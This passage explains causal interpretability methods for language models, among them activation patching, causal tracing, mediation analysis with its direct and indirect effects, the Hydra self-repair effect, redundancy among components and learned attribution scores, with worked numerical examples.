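It is also hard to check that the training removed only the intended concept. Amini and colleagues warn that this check is often impossible for interventions on internal states, and their results suggest why. They trained classifiers to predict grammatical gender from the vectors of Spanish sentences. Accuracy was above 90 percent on ordinary text but only about 60 percent after they added copies of the sentences with the gender reversed. The classifiers had apparently relied on other features that correlate with gender. Training BERT to make such a classifier fail would remove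 those features too, and CausaLM's control term protects only the concepts the analyst thought of.

A model may also represent a concept differently in each sentence. Amini and colleagues looked for the main direction in which a noun's vector changes with its gender or number. This direction was almost the same as the average effect (a cosine similarity of about 0.99), and it separated most masculine nouns from feminine ones. But in BERT and RoBERTa it accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation that gender and number caused, so deleting it would leave much of the effect in place. Their alternative, rewriting the sentence, also produces errors. A native speaker accepted only 73 of 100 sampled rewrites.

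### Exchanging internal states

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, copies an internal state from a run on one input into a run on another, without changing the model's parameters. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with the prompts "The manager" and "The managers", which call for "is" and "are" respectively. The analyst first runs the model on "The managers" and stores the output of one component, such as an attention head. The analyst then runs it on "The manager" and records the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Finally, the analyst runs "The manager" again, replaces the component's output with the stored one, and lets the rest of the network recompute from there. The resulting change in the logit difference is the component's indirect effect.

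This is the effect of the component, not of the plural ending, because the plural could change many components at once and the patch transfers only one of them.

The result again depends on what replaces the component's output. An analyst can patch in the component's output from another input, or use zeros or its average output. Mueller considers zeros unprincipled for most components. Averages can also be off-distribution. For example, if the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle, their average is inside the circle, a state the network never produces. The network did produce the patched output, although perhaps never in combination with the states around it.

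*Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes causal tracing, a version that works in the opposite direction. To find where a model stores the location of the Space Needle, the analyst adds random noise to the vectors of "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less probable. The analyst then restores one internal state at a time from the run without noise and measures how much of the probability returns. The original 2022 experiments pointed to feed-forward layers (which process each token position separately) at the subject's tokens, and then to attention layers that carry the information to the last token.

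The survey, dated April 2026, calls interventions inside the network the gold standard for finding the components responsible for a behavior. It defines the effect of an intervention as the change in output when all other causal factors are held constant. That condition can only apply to factors that don't depend on the component being changed. The later layers must be free to change, and their changes become part of the measured effect.

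### Direct and indirect effects that don't add up

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used exchanged states to study gender bias. A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts, in this case a neuron or an attention head. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains the method with the prompt "The nurse said that". The analyst measures the probability of "she" relative to "he" as the next word, then replaces "nurse" with a word of definite gender, such as "man". The resulting change in relative probability is the total effect.

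The analyst measures the natural indirect effect by keeping "nurse" in the prompt but giving one attention head the output it would have with "man". To measure the natural direct effect, the analyst replaces "nurse" with "man" in the prompt but holds the head at its output for "nurse".

Vig and colleagues compared ratios of probabilities, but the definitions are simpler as differences. Let $f(a,b)$ be the output when the input is $a$ and the mediator has the value it would take under input $b$. When the input changes from 0 to 1, the effects are

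$$\begin{aligned}\text{total}&=f(1,1)-f(0,0),\\ \text{natural direct}&=f(1,0)-f(0,0),\\ \text{natural indirect}&=f(0,1)-f(0,0).\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that $x$ is 1 if a token is present and 0 if it isn't. The mediator copies it, so $m=x$, and the output is $y=x\times m$. Adding the token changes the output from 0 to 1, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect is $1\times0-0=0$, and the indirect effect is $0\times1-0=0$. Neither route has any effect on its own, even though the token fully determines the output.

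The missing amount is the interaction between the input and the mediator:

$$\text{total}=\text{direct}+\text{indirect}+\big[f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)\big].$$

The term in brackets is 1 in this example. In the invented example of a professor's hint, the natural direct effect was 0.13 and the natural indirect effect was 0.32. These sum to 0.45, and adding the interaction of −0.04 gives the total effect of 0.41.

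As in the two splits of the hint example, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect if the analyst measures one of them with the other argument of $f$ held at 1 instead of 0. For the product, measuring the indirect effect as $f(1,1)-f(1,0)$ attributes the whole effect to the mediator, and measuring the direct effect as $f(1,1)-f(0,1)$ attributes it all to the direct route.

Products like this occur in real networks. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, many modern language models have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two quantities computed from the same input. If a token raises both from about 0 to 1, patching either one alone into a run without the token leaves their product near 0.

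Vig and colleagues found that gender bias was concentrated in a small part of the network and that some components amplified it while others repressed it. They also report that the bias could be decomposed into a direct and an indirect part. If there are interactions, these two parts alone may not account for the bias in other models.

### The Hydra effect

A component's measured effect can also be small because other components compensate when it is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball).

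They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The first approximates the layer's direct effect. Every layer adds its output to a running total, from which the network computes the logits, so they could calculate how much one layer's output contributes directly to the logit of the most likely token. The second is the total effect, the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with its output for another prompt. They averaged the results over 15 replacement prompts because single replacements were noisy.

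For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time and recalculated the direct contribution of every later layer. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more after they removed attention layer 18. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less when an attention layer that supports that token was missing.

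At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. If such a layer contributes 2.0 directly to the logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. An analyst who sees only this drop would underestimate what the layer did in the intact network.

A component's total effect can be small for different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with an output $y=x+g$, where $x$ is one component's contribution and $g$ is the response of later ones. In the first case, the later components cancel the contribution, so $g=-x$ and $y$ is always 0. In the second, they add nothing while $x$ has its normal value, and add that value when $x$ is removed. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but $x$ contributes to the final output only in the second.

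The direct effect can't fully replace the total effect. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act by changing what later layers compute. The total effect is the relevant measure for deleting a layer. Explaining how the intact network produced an answer also requires examining how later layers respond.

The experiment covers only one kind of task and whole layers rather than individual attention heads, but earlier researchers had found similar "backup heads" in the small version of GPT-2. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues offer only a conjecture about the cause.

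### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that backup components illustrate a general weakness in defining a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock or without Billy's, so by this definition neither rock caused the break. This situation, called overdetermination, corresponds to redundancy among tokens.

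If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which has no effect unless somebody stops hers. The Hydra effect is similar, but the backup is only partial, so removing the first component lowers the output a little. Removing the backup while the first component still works may change nothing. The analyst can discover the backup only after removing the first component.

It is unclear how often true overdetermination occurs. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Components with similar functions often add to each other's effects, so removing any one of them still makes a measurable difference. But researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so their explanations can leave out components with small remaining effects. Mueller argues that missing even a few components is a problem, because networks may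 store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the method would systematically miss those kinds.

His other objection is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it. Similarly, a token can strongly change a neuron that strongly affects the output, yet have little effect on the output itself, for example if it also activates something that cancels the neuron's effect.

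The chain holds if every path from the token to the output runs through the neuron and the token can give the neuron each of its possible values. Mueller considers this unlikely for single neurons or attention heads, because a network has so many parallel paths. These conditions are more plausible for the whole running total between two layers, but that total is hard to interpret.

Requiring every component to affect the final output also has a drawback, as Mueller found in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Earlier researchers had diagrammed how the model continues numbered lists, but their diagram showed no inputs to a component that detects sequences. Mueller repeated the analysis with that component's activity, rather than the next token, as the outcome. He found a chain from components that detect individual numbers, through components that detect lists of numbers, to components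 that detect increasing sequences. He recommends keeping some of these local links, treating each as a claim about only the two components it connects, and testing the result on varied texts.

### Patching in both directions

One remedy for missed causes is to patch in both directions. Besides removing a component's contribution from the original run, the analyst inserts it into the run on the other input. Suppose the output is 1 with components A and B both in their original state and 0 with neither:

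| How A and B combine | Drop when A is removed from the original run | Rise when A is inserted into the other run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 0 |
| They don't interact | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mueller endorses this approach, which other researchers had proposed, and extends it to cases without a matched pair of inputs. In those cases, the analyst can switch off an active component and strongly activate an inactive one.

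For two components, patching in both directions can't miss a joint effect. The total change is the drop from removing A plus the rise from inserting B alone:

$$f(AB)-f(\varnothing)=\big[f(AB)-f(B)\big]+\big[f(B)-f(\varnothing)\big].$$

If the total is nonzero, at least one of the two terms is too. This guarantee fails for three components. If the output is 1 whenever at least two of the three are in their original state, and 0 otherwise, removing any one from the original run doesn't change the output, and neither does inserting any one into the other run.

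Backup components cause a further difficulty. A backup is inactive in the original run because the main component is working, so copying its stored state into another run has no effect. To see what the backup can do, the analyst has to remove the main component and let the backup recompute its output. Choosing between copying and recomputing is like choosing between re-scoring a stored response and generating a new one.

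Joint interventions find all of these cases, but, as with tokens, there are usually too many combinations to test. Even the Chinchilla model's 32 attention layers have about 4.3 billion subsets, each needing a separate run for every prompt, and there are far more neurons than layers. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a set of components by repeatedly adding the one that helps most. But a greedy search that starts by removing components from the intact network can fail at the first step, because removing one of two perfect duplicates has no effect.

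### Learning which components matter

Even patching every component once takes a lot of compute in a large model. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, researchers often estimate the effects with gradients first, then patch only the most promising components. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each component, so it is reliable only for small changes and can miss interactions. For the product $x\times m$, both slopes are 0 when $x$ and $m$ are 0. When both are 1, both slopes are 1, so the gradient predicts that the product will fall by 2 if both drop to 0, but it falls by only 1.

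Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead learn the scores by intervening on many components at once. They start with a score of zero for every component and a set of paired inputs. In each training step, they choose a random number $k$ of components to keep and replace component $i$'s output with the mixture

$$\alpha_i h_i+(1-\alpha_i)h_i',\qquad \alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k).$$

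Here $h_i$ is the component's output in the current run, $h_i'$ is its stored output for the other input, and $s_i$ is its score. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is a constant that makes the weights $\alpha_i$ sum to $k$. The method then adjusts the scores to bring the network closer to its original answer. After many steps with different values of $k$, the scores give the order in which to keep the components. The same procedure can rank the weight changes between two versions of a model.

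The training can in principle capture backups and other joint effects, because the components it keeps still compute their own outputs. But it produces only one score per component. If two components are perfect duplicates, the best ranking places one early and the other late, since the second adds nothing once the first is there. A component that would be sufficient by itself can therefore get a low score.

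The method ranked first on a public benchmark for locating responsible components, with an average score of 5.6 to the runner-up's 1.95. The benchmark used four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The score is the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers when only the top-ranked components keep their original state, averaged over different numbers of components and scaled so that the intact network scores 1. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected components favor the right answer far more strongly than the network does, rather than reproducing its behavior, probably because the ranking leaves out components that oppose that answer.

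Arora and colleagues recognize that the score can exceed 1 and add a second measure, which rewards small sets of components that still rank the right answer higher. Their method was the best on that measure for some kinds of component and close behind Integrated Gradients for others.

These results don't show how much the joint interventions contributed, because the method trains on the same logit gap that the benchmark measures, which gives it an advantage over methods that don't. Its rankings of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks also resembled those from patching one component at a time. Interactions may have had little influence on which of these large components ranked highest in the benchmark's tasks, most of which use short templates or multiple-choice questions.

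The learned scores are also averages over a dataset, so a component that matters for only a few inputs can rank low. Arora and colleagues propose training a second model to predict separate scores for each input, but they leave this to future work.
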